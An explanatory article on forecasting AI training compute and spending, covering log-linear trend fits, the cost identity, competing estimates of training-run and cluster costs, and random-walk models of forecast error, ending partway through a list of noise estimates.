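# Extrapolating constant growth rates in compute spending: the historical record and the limits of log-linear fits

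## What is being extrapolated: compute, its price and the money spent

Developers train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips at once, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on example data. Training compute is the number of those operations in the final run that produces the finished model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For more than a decade, training compute has grown by a roughly steady factor each year, and spending has grown with it. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate both trends, assuming that compute and spending will each keep growing at a constant rate.

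Forecasters care about compute because models trained with more of it have so far consistently performed better. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research institute Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the leading models of their time) has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and moving to better chips. Better chips make each operation cheaper, but far too slowly to offset the growth in compute, so spending has to rise too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) states that sustaining recent growth requires exponentially increasing capital, and that the largest developers already plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

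### Constant growth on a logarithmic scale

Take a quantity that starts at X₀ and multiplies by a factor g every year. After t years it stands at

X(t) = X₀ · gᵗ

On an ordinary chart this curve lies almost flat for years and then climbs out of the frame. Taking logarithms to base 10 turns it into

log₁₀ X(t) = log₁₀ X₀ + t · log₁₀ g

which is a straight line in t. On a logarithmic axis equal heights stand for equal multiplications, so the step from $1 million to $10 million is as tall as the step from $1 billion to $10 billion. A log-linear fit is the straight line that best matches the logarithms of the data, and extending it to 2030 assumes that g stays the same until then.

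The slope of the line, log₁₀ g, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Growth of 5 times a year is 0.70 OOM per year, because log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70. To go back, raise 10 to the slope: 0.5 OOM per year is 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times a year. The doubling time in years is log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, divided by the slope. At 0.70 OOM per year that comes to 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. (Growth "of 70%" is a factor of 1.7, not 0.7, a slip that is easy to make when sources mix percentages and factors.)

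Orders of magnitude (OOM) per year is the least familiar of these units but the most convenient, because growth rates in OOM can be added and subtracted instead of multiplied and divided.

Straight lines on this scale can make large sums look small. If spending multiplies by 3.5 each year, each year's spending is 2.5 times the total for all earlier years. Small differences in slope also matter more than they appear to. Over five years, growth of 2.4 times a year compounds to a factor of about 80, and growth of 3.5 times a year to about 525.

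### From compute to cost

The cost of a training run, C, is the number of operations, F, divided by the number of operations bought per dollar, P:

C = F / P

In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction, and the same holds for the yearly changes:

growth in training cost = growth in training compute − growth in price-performance (all in OOM per year)

According to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOM. The difference is 0.53 OOM per year, so the cost of the largest runs should rise by a factor of about 3.4 (10^0.53) a year. Epoch AI's own figure is 3.5.

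The gap is small and has ordinary explanations. The two trends cover different years, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Inflation also has a small effect. Epoch AI measures the 49% yearly gain in constant 2025 dollars; in nominal dollars the gain is 45%, which raises the implied cost growth to almost 3.45 times a year. Statistical uncertainty has a larger effect than either. The 90% confidence interval for the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar is 36% to 66%, which implies that cost grows 3.0 to 3.7 times a year. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth, 4 to 6 times a year, gives a wider range of 2.7 to 4.0.

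The identity also simplifies, because the statistics measure price-performance as peak computing speed per dollar of hardware, whereas P is the number of operations a run actually performs per dollar it costs. The two differ by the hardware's useful life and the fraction of peak speed that developers achieve in practice. These factors don't affect the growth rates as long as they stay constant. If developers achieve a larger fraction of peak speed over time, cost grows more slowly than the subtraction suggests, and if owners must write chips off sooner, it grows faster.

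Spending gets so much attention because it accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute. Of the 0.70 OOM gained each year, 0.53 comes from larger budgets and 0.17 from cheaper computation. If budgets for the largest runs stopped growing while chips kept improving at the same pace, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of less than a year and a half.

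### Four quantities that go by the name of compute spending

The identity concerns the cost of a training run, but writers on AI use "compute spending" for at least four different sums. The largest is more than 1,000 times the smallest, and they grow at different rates.

The narrowest measure of spending is the cost of one final training run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that this cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 for the most compute-intensive models (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). It includes energy and the run's share of the hardware price, spread over time. It excludes salaries and earlier experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is much higher, at 3.5 times a year, and the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the period and models included in the fit.

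Developers rarely publish the dollar cost of a training run, but a rough calculation is possible for xAI's Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was the largest known run in mid-2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus cluster cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a chip lasts four years and runs at 40% of its peak, it performs about 5 × 10²² operations in its lifetime. The run therefore uses up the equivalent of 10,000 chips, worth $350 million, excluding energy. Other plausible assumptions could halve or double that figure.

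The cost of final training runs may have grown more slowly than 3.5 times a year lately. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Over those forty months, that is growth of about 2 times a year. However, cost estimates exist for only some models, so the chart could be missing a more expensive run.

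Buying the cluster costs much more than a single run, because the owner pays for the whole machine at the start, while a run occupies it for a fraction of its life. Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. If that continued, the leading system of June 2030 would cost $200 billion. Newer sites are already far larger than Colossus was in March 2025. The largest known in mid-2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle. Epoch AI put its capital cost at $35 billion, though that sum covers more than the computing hardware.

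The cost of a training run cannot keep growing faster than the price of the cluster it runs on. If run costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and cluster prices by 1.9, each year's runs would have to take up about 1.8 times as much of a cluster's working life as the previous year's, by lasting longer or displacing other work, unless developers spread them over several clusters.

The third sum is a developer's yearly compute bill. It covers all the company's computing, including research experiments and service to paying customers, and much of it is rent for machines that other firms own. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of about $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is quadrupling each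 year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, when its spending was $8.95 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Such a bill does not follow hardware prices closely. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, which attributes the loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. This short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's bill, and its price reflected how urgently Anthropic needed it. Putting the fourfold annual growth into the identity as if it were growth in training cost would therefore misstate both what the money covers and the price of compute.

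The broadest measure is industry capital expenditure (capex), the money that the largest cloud and data-center companies, the hyperscalers, spend on long-lived assets. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, and company guidance of $720–740 billion for the full year. Epoch AI added Oracle and fitted a log-linear trend to the quarters from spring 2023 to early 2026, which gave growth of about 70% a year. Growth has been faster since then. Capital spending by the same five firms doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Murugaboopathy (2026) in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*.

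Definitions of capital spending vary. Epoch AI counts cash payments for property and equipment, and Fitzgerald adds finance leases, under which a company commits to later payments for an asset it uses now. Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Google spent about 35% of its investment in technical infrastructure on data centers, which last 7 to 40 years, and the rest on servers and networking equipment, which last about six.

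| Quantity | Recent size | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Source of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | about $350 million (rough calculation for Grok 4) | 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $7 billion (Colossus, March 2025) | 1.9× | 0.28 | 13 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Developer's yearly compute bill | $40 billion (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annualised) | 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
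| Industry capex | $720–740 billion (four firms, 2026 guidance) | 1.7× | 0.23 | 16 months | Epoch AI |

The last row provides a check on the identity. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.40 OOM. Subtracting 0.17 for price-performance leaves 0.23 OOM, which matches the 70% growth that Epoch AI found in capex. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the capex figures include much besides chips, but it suggests that the subtraction works for the whole industry as well as for single runs.

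The growth rates in these rows also constrain each other. A developer's bill can grow 4x a year in an industry growing 1.7x a year only while that developer takes a rising share of the industry's capacity. That share can still rise, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. But if both rates held, Anthropic's bill alone would overtake the capex of the four largest firms in about three and a half years. At least one of the rates therefore has to change, which a forecaster who extrapolates only the faster one will miss.

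### A trend in prices and a trend in decisions

Cost differs in kind from the two technical quantities on the right of the identity, compute and price-performance. Price-performance mostly reflects engineering. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, by Epoch AI's estimate. Progress is uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to dominate sales. Margins also affect price-performance. Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI prices at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. Still, engineers don't lose the knowledge of how to build a better chip once they have worked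 it out.

Budgets, by contrast, can fall as well as rise. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, annual spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rose to $241 billion and $416 billion in the next two years. A log-linear fit through those years would give a single growth rate that no company chose. Companies publish their actual plans as guidance, and they revise them during the year. In Fitzgerald's table, the four largest firms' plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. By October, Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity, and Meta had raised the low end of its own by the same amount. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected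 at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

Financial analysts expect hyperscaler capex to level off after 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's series is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Growth of 70% a year from the series' 2026 figure of $777 billion would bring capex to $6.5 trillion in 2030.

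## Fitting the trend in training cost, 2018 to 2026

Published estimates of how fast training cost grows range from 0.2 to 1.0 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or a factor of 1.6 to 10 per year. They come from much the same method, which is to estimate what each model cost, take logarithms and fit a straight line. They differ mainly because they cover different models and start in different years.

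### OpenAI's compute trend, converted to dollars

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 to 3.5 months, or growing by about 1.1 OOM (more than tenfold) per year. Lohn and Musser, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2022, converted this into a cost trend by subtracting growth in price-performance. They estimated that price-performance doubled every four years, or grew by 0.08 OOM per year, which left cost growing by about 1.0 OOM per year. At that rate, a single run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2027.

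Lohn and Musser's method also implied that the most expensive training run of 2021 cost $450 million. In Epoch AI's list of estimated training costs, in 2023 dollars, the most expensive model of 2021 is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model by Microsoft and Nvidia, at $4 million. The projection was about 100 times too high. They had apparently carried OpenAI's growth rate forward from 2018–2019 to 2021, but the highest training cost did not rise for much of that time. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, had already cost $4 million in December 2019.

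### Estimating what a model cost

Ben Cottier fitted dollar costs instead, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). His sample held 124 systems published between June 2009 and July 2022. Developers often do not say how many chips they used or for how long, so he worked from estimates of training compute:

hardware cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilization × hardware life)

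Cottier set utilization, the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, at 35% for every system, and hardware life at two years.

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is an example. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations on Nvidia V100 chips, which have a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 35% of that speed, the run needs about 2 million chip-hours. Spreading the price of a V100 over two years gives $0.52 an hour, so the run cost roughly $1 million. Cottier's estimate was $1.1 million, excluding electricity, which he put at about $167,000.

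Another estimate for GPT-3 is $4.6 million. Its assumptions of 25% utilization and a rental price of $1.50 an hour account for nearly all of the fourfold gap. Constant errors like these do not change the slope, so Cottier trusted his growth rates more than any of his dollar figures.

He priced the chips in two ways. For all 124 systems, he assumed that price-performance followed the general trend for graphics chips, doubling every 2.5 years. For the 48 systems he knew had used Nvidia chips, he used the price and speed of the actual chip. The first method gave cost growth of 0.51 OOM per year and the second gave 0.44. The difference came from the smaller sample's flatter slope, since applying the general trend to the same 48 systems also gave 0.44.

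Cottier measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program drew 124 systems at random from the sample of 124, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to them. It repeated this 1,000 times. The estimate is the average of the 1,000 slopes, and the 90% confidence interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. In every draw, the program also multiplied each system's compute by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 to allow for errors in the compute estimates. This hardly affected the slope, since independent errors largely cancel out.

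A weighted mixture of the two methods gave growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude per year (90% interval: 0.37 to 0.56), or a factor of 3.1. The interval reflects how much the slope depends on which systems were in the sample. It does not include uncertainty about whether developers will keep raising their budgets at the same rate.

### Why the largest systems gave a flatter line

The average system in such a sample is far smaller than systems at the frontier. The average system cost about $80,000 in mid-2022 according to Cottier's fitted line, while the most expensive, Google's Minerva, cost an estimated $3.27 million. He therefore also fitted a line to 25 "large-scale" systems published since late 2015 that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Their cost grew by only 0.2 OOM per year (a factor of 1.6), with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.4 OOM.

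Much of this comes from a few early outliers, because even one very high point near the start of a short series flattens the fitted line. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, cost $1.5 million by Cottier's estimate. That is 3.7 orders of magnitude above the line for all systems, or about 5,000 times the typical cost. No other system in the sample cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG four years later. The record cost only doubled from AlphaGo Zero to Minerva, growing 18% a year.

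The choice of dates has a similar effect even in the full sample. A fit to all systems from September 2015 onward gives 0.44 OOM per year. Starting on October 20, 2017, just after DeepMind had published the last of its AlphaGo systems, gives 0.58. Starting two years later thus raises the estimated growth rate from 2.8 to 3.8 times a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 25 over a decade. The confidence intervals overlap (0.27 to 0.61 and 0.35 to 0.80), so it isn't possible to tell from these data which rate is right.

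Cottier's method of selecting large-scale systems probably flattened the line further. In a later study, Cottier and colleagues compared several rules for choosing frontier models, and most gave similar slopes. The exception was choosing the models furthest above the compute trend, which excluded many early models and produced a flatter cost line. Cottier had selected the large-scale systems on much the same basis.

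The two slopes could not both last. If the average system's cost grows by 0.51 OOM per year and the large systems' cost by 0.2, the average catches up around the start of 2026. By 2030 the fitted lines put the average system at $500 million and a large one at $80 million, which is impossible. Cottier saw the problem but still took the flatter line as evidence that spending at the frontier was growing more slowly.

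### When a run would cost $233 billion

Cottier then asked when the most expensive run would reach $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. In base-10 logarithms, Minerva's cost of $3.27 million is 6.51 and $233 billion is 11.37, a gap of 4.86 OOM. At 0.49 OOM per year, the gap would close 9.9 years after mid-2022.

| Extrapolation | Starting cost | Growth (OOM per year) | Year a run reaches $233 billion (90% interval) |
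|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, all systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 (2031–2036) |
| Naive, large-scale systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 (2035–2071) |
| Cottier's independent impression | $200 million, 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 (2032–2065) |
| Cottier's best guess, weighing others' views | $380 million, 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 (2033–2062) |

The best guess involved a good deal of judgement, as Cottier said himself. He combined the growth rates for all systems and large-scale systems, which gave 0.39 OOM per year, and then halved the result. He did so mainly because of a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which spending on the largest run doubles only every two years after 2025. The best guess has the same slope as the trend for large-scale systems, but it reaches $233 billion seven years earlier than that trend because Cottier also corrected for biases in his cost estimates,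 which gave it a much higher starting cost.

The starting point of the naive projections was already out of date when Cottier published them on January 31, 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so nobody outside the company could have included it in a dataset. Cottier and colleagues later estimated GPT-4's cost at $40 million, 12 times Minerva's.

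This 12-fold error in the starting cost moves the projected dates less than the choice of slope does. When the projection starts from GPT-4's cost and release date, the cost reaches $233 billion in about 2031 instead of 2032 at 0.49 OOM per year, and in 2042 instead of 2047 on the large-scale slope. Choosing one slope over the other moves the date by more than ten years.

### The ten largest models at release

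Cottier and colleagues replaced the two samples with one, consisting of the models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. This left 41 models with usable data, published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. The selection rule doesn't depend on how many small models the database contains, unlike a rule based on distance from a trend line. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models gave similar growth rates.

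They also replaced the fixed two-year chip life in the cost formula with the assumption that chips lose value at the rate at which newer chips improve. That rate is 0.14 OOM per year, so a chip is worth 72% of its price after one year. They added servers, networking equipment and electricity to the formula, and found that chips alone account for only 44% of the average cost.

This produced the growth rate of 2.4 times a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. The original version, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, reported the same rate with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The revised paper's 90% interval, 2.0 to 2.9, is narrower at least partly because of the lower confidence level. Pricing the same kind of models at cloud rental rates roughly doubled the dollar figures but gave almost the same growth, 2.5 times a year. Individual models are widely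 scattered around the fitted line, which accounts for 58% of the variation in log cost.

Google does not sell its own chips, known as TPUs, so the study had to estimate their cost, at around $5,000 each. Excluding the models trained on TPUs left only 22 and raised the estimated growth in training cost to a factor of about 3 per year. Some of that increase probably comes from excluding AlphaGo Zero and its relatives. Excluding later Google models such as Gemini Ultra, which were cheap for their size, would also steepen the trend.

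The cost estimate for a single model is much less certain than the growth rate. The 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. Few real costs are available to check the estimates against. The log that Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, but the study's main method gives $700,000.

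### The price of the machines

Pilz and colleagues found that the price of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year, with a narrow interval of 1.8 to 2.1. They give two reasons why this is slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth in training cost. The first is that training runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year, so each run used up more of its machine's value. This more than accounts for the gap, since 1.9 times 1.4 is about 2.7. The second is the growing cost of research staff, but this cannot explain the gap because the 2.4 figure includes only hardware and energy.

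The estimated growth rate also depends on which machines are sampled. Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to the purchase price of the hardware used to train frontier models, and found growth of 2.5 times a year (2.1 to 3.0). Pilz and colleagues counted the leading machines whatever their use. Their leader in 2019 was Summit, a $200 million US government machine built for science. Like AlphaGo Zero, it is a high early point outside the commercial race that followed. The computing speed of company-owned systems grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for public ones, so a cost line for companies alone would probably be steeper. Pilz and colleagues' dataset also covers only 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, and even a narrow interval would not account for the missing machines.

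### The 2026 estimate and the models behind it

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard puts growth in training cost at 3.5 times a year, the highest estimate since the CSET projection, but does not give an interval or list the models behind it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, cites both of Epoch AI's rates and gives a start year for each: 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020.

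| Fit | Data | OOM per year | Factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 (compute, not cost) | largest training runs | 1.1 | more than 10 | – |
| Cottier, 2023 | 124 systems, 2009–2022 | 0.49 | 3.1 | 2.3–3.6 |
| Cottier, 2023 | 25 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Cottier and colleagues, revised 2025 | 41 models in the top ten at release, 2015–2023 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 |
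| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 (cluster price) | 57 leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | not listed | 0.54 | 3.5 | not given |

The step from 2.4 to 3.5 may reflect which models are included rather than a recent acceleration. Epoch AI publishes a list of costs for 59 models, and a least-squares line through all of them rises by a factor of about 2.8 a year. A line through only the 33 language models published since the start of 2020 rises by a factor of about 4 a year. Both rates are approximate because the listed costs are rounded, but restricting the sample clearly steepens the line. The restriction removes AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, two expensive early game-playing systems. Epoch AI's page still gives the growth rate as 2.4.

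Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the only one of those 33 models from after August 2024. Without it, the line still rises by a factor of 3.8 a year. Leaving out LUKE as well, a 2020 language model that cost only $4,000 to train, lowers the factor to 3.4. So the fit gives a rate close to 3.5 without any data from 2025 or 2026. If Epoch AI's current figure rests on similar data, it mostly describes how spending grew between 2020 and mid-2024.

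The list has no models from 2026 because developers disclose too little to estimate their cost. It also lacks earlier ones such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI reportedly trained across several supercomputers. Even the cost estimate for Grok 4 relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and estimated that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At rental prices of around $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million, and a calculation from depreciation and electricity gives the same figure. Because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, their agreement does not confirm that number. Both results are higher than the rough figure of $350 million, which excludes electricity.

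Missing models can bias the estimated growth rate in either direction. If developers have not disclosed their most expensive runs, costs have grown faster than the fitted line shows. But companies also have a reason to advertise record runs, as xAI did, so the few recent models with estimates may be unusually expensive, which would make the fitted line too steep. Only one model represents more than two years of frontier training, which is too little data to tell which bias applies.

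### Projections against later estimates

The accuracy of Cottier's projections for the start of 2025 depends heavily on the date used to check them. The naive projection, which assumed growth of 0.49 OOM per year from Minerva, gave $60 million. This was close to the $50 million cost of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, then the most expensive model on Epoch AI's list, while Cottier's best guess of $380 million was far too high. Grok 4 came out six months later at a cost of about $500 million. The naive projection had reached only $100 million by then, so the best guess was much closer. The projection from the large-scale slope was much too low on both dates. It gave roughly $10 million for the start of 2025, and by July it was too low by a factor of almost 40.

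Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million and applied growth of 2.4 times a year. Grok 4 cost more than the roughly $300 million this implied for July 2025. Continued growth from Grok 4's cost would have reached $1 billion by spring 2026 at 2.4 times a year, or by early 2026 at 3.5 times a year, but no public estimate shows a run that expensive. In July 2026, the highest cost charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* was only about ten times GPT-4's.

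That does not show that the projection failed, because Grok 4 may already have passed the mark. The usual error range for a single model would put its cost anywhere between $150 million and $2 billion. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, about 20 times the cost of the most expensive 2024 model on the list. He may have been counting more than the final run, or known of runs missing from the list. Forecasts for late 2027 are lower than the trend lines. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports projections of $1–3 billion per frontier model, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year from Grok 4 would give about $4 billion and growth of 3.5 times about $10 billion.

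Outsiders can check clusters more easily, because satellites can photograph them and owners need permits to build them. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading machine in June 2026 would have $14 billion of hardware, computing power equal to 500,000 H100 chips and a power demand of 600 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed the New Carlisle data center at 700,000 H100 equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, with a capital cost of $35 billion. Subtracting $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings, the figure Pilz and colleagues use, leaves about $24 billion for hardware. By November SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 led Epoch AI's dashboard with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, more than the extrapolation predicted for June 2027. H100 equivalents are not a standardised unit, but the largest sites seem to be about a year ahead of the extrapolation.

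Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, has mentioned a training run costing $140 billion by 2030, which he called a naive extrapolation. Growth of 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $500 million gives the same amount at the start of 2030. That figure does not fit well with the $200 billion cluster that Pilz and colleagues project for June 2030. If chips lose value at 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, a run would have to occupy that entire cluster for more than three years to use up $140 billion of its value. GPT-4's run used up about a twentieth of the value of its $800 million hardware. Both projections could come true only if developers spread a single run over several clusters of record size.

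## How quickly forecast error grows, and why early data hide a ceiling

Cottier and colleagues estimate that training cost grew 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, with a 90% interval. That interval is for the slope of a line fitted to past data. It would also apply to future growth only if the slope never changed and costs scattered around the line independently of one another.

### What the interval on a slope leaves out

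The costs of different models can deviate from the trend line together. If one developer builds an unusually large cluster and its competitors follow, most new models lie above the line for several years. A standard fit treats each model as independent evidence, so its uncertainty interval is too narrow. Forty-one models from a handful of companies may provide no more information than a much smaller number of independent observations.

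The growth rate can also change. Adding more models narrows the interval, but it does nothing to stop developers from changing their plans.

The interval also doesn't account for errors in the cost estimates that drift over time and so change the fitted slope. Suppose the estimates ran from half the true cost at the start of an eight-year period to twice the true cost at the end. The fitted slope would be about 0.075 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year too steep, almost as much as the interval's half-width of 0.08 OOM per year. The choice of sample matters as much, since leaving out the models trained on Google's chips moves the estimate outside the interval.

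### Forecast error in a random walk

A fit to a straight line implies that deviations are temporary. If this year's cost is twice the trend, next year's forecast is back on the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a different model for the cost of technologies, a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate instead of fading.

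This seems the better description of AI spending. A company that has built a cluster twice as large as the trend implied still has it a year later, along with the power contracts and staff to run it. But a company that has overbuilt might pause for a year, which would pull spending back towards the trend.

To forecast h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add h times the estimated drift to the latest value. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

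forecast error = h × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next h shocks

The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²h. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift error by h multiplies its variance by h². Together this gives

variance of forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The second comes from estimating the drift from a short record, and it exceeds the first once the forecast covers more years than the data. Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same few years, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.4 for eight yearly changes and 2 for five.

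### How the formula performed

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date without using any later data. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. Each forecast used only the previous five yearly changes.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. When they assumed that 63% of each shock recurs in the following year, the model matched the errors at nearly all horizons. The 63% figure is somewhat uncertain because they chose it to match the errors, and direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 25%.

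Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the maximum of 16 yearly changes in the main test. If growth rates had changed often, old data would have been misleading and longer records would not have helped. Some technologies had breaks in their trends, but these were too rare or too small to ruin the forecasts.

The test makes the method look better than it should in one respect, because it excludes technologies that a forecaster at the time could not have known to drop. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

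*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. The two best known are a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For a typical technology, the square root of the error (in natural logarithms) grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the rules.

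The two rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, a constant fall per doubling is also a constant fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even when given the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have.

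Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule that combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but produced such large and inconsistent forecast errors that they left it out of the final comparison.

### Why budgets may be harder to forecast than costs

These studies tested forecasts of unit cost. Total spending also depends on the quantity bought, which tends to be more erratic than price. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, yearly production was noisier than unit cost for about two thirds of the technologies. For wind turbines the noise was 0.25 OOM in production and only 0.02 OOM in cost. Transistors and computer memory were exceptions, with noisier costs than production.

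Those figures also cover whole industries, where the decisions of many buyers partly average out. The cost of the world's most expensive training run depends on one or two companies, so it is probably noisier still. Lafond and colleagues show that adding up production over time smooths out most of the yearly variation, so a chart of cumulative AI spending would look steadier than the budgets behind it.

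Budgets may also depart from exponential growth more systematically. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production does, based on exploratory work. They noted that growth in wind energy changed abruptly around 1988, and that a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from its past growth would have been far too optimistic. Unlike a tenfold fall in a technology's cost, a tenfold increase in a budget requires someone to supply more money.

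### A four-year forecast of training cost

The formula needs a value for K, the yearly noise, and nobody has a good one for training cost. This example assumes 0.25 OOM, so that growth in a typical year is above or below average by a factor of 1.8. Several rough comparisons give values on either side:

- Vanguard's figures for hyperscaler capital expenditure from 2022 to 2026 give 0.13 OOM, from only four yearly changes.
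- Farmer and Lafond found that faster-changing technologies are noisier. Extending their two fitted relationships to a quantity that changes by a factor of 2.4 a year gives 0.20 and 0.30 OOM.
- The record training cost has alternated between flat years and tenfold jumps, so its yearly changes vary by roughly 0.5 OOM, partly because of errors in the estimates.

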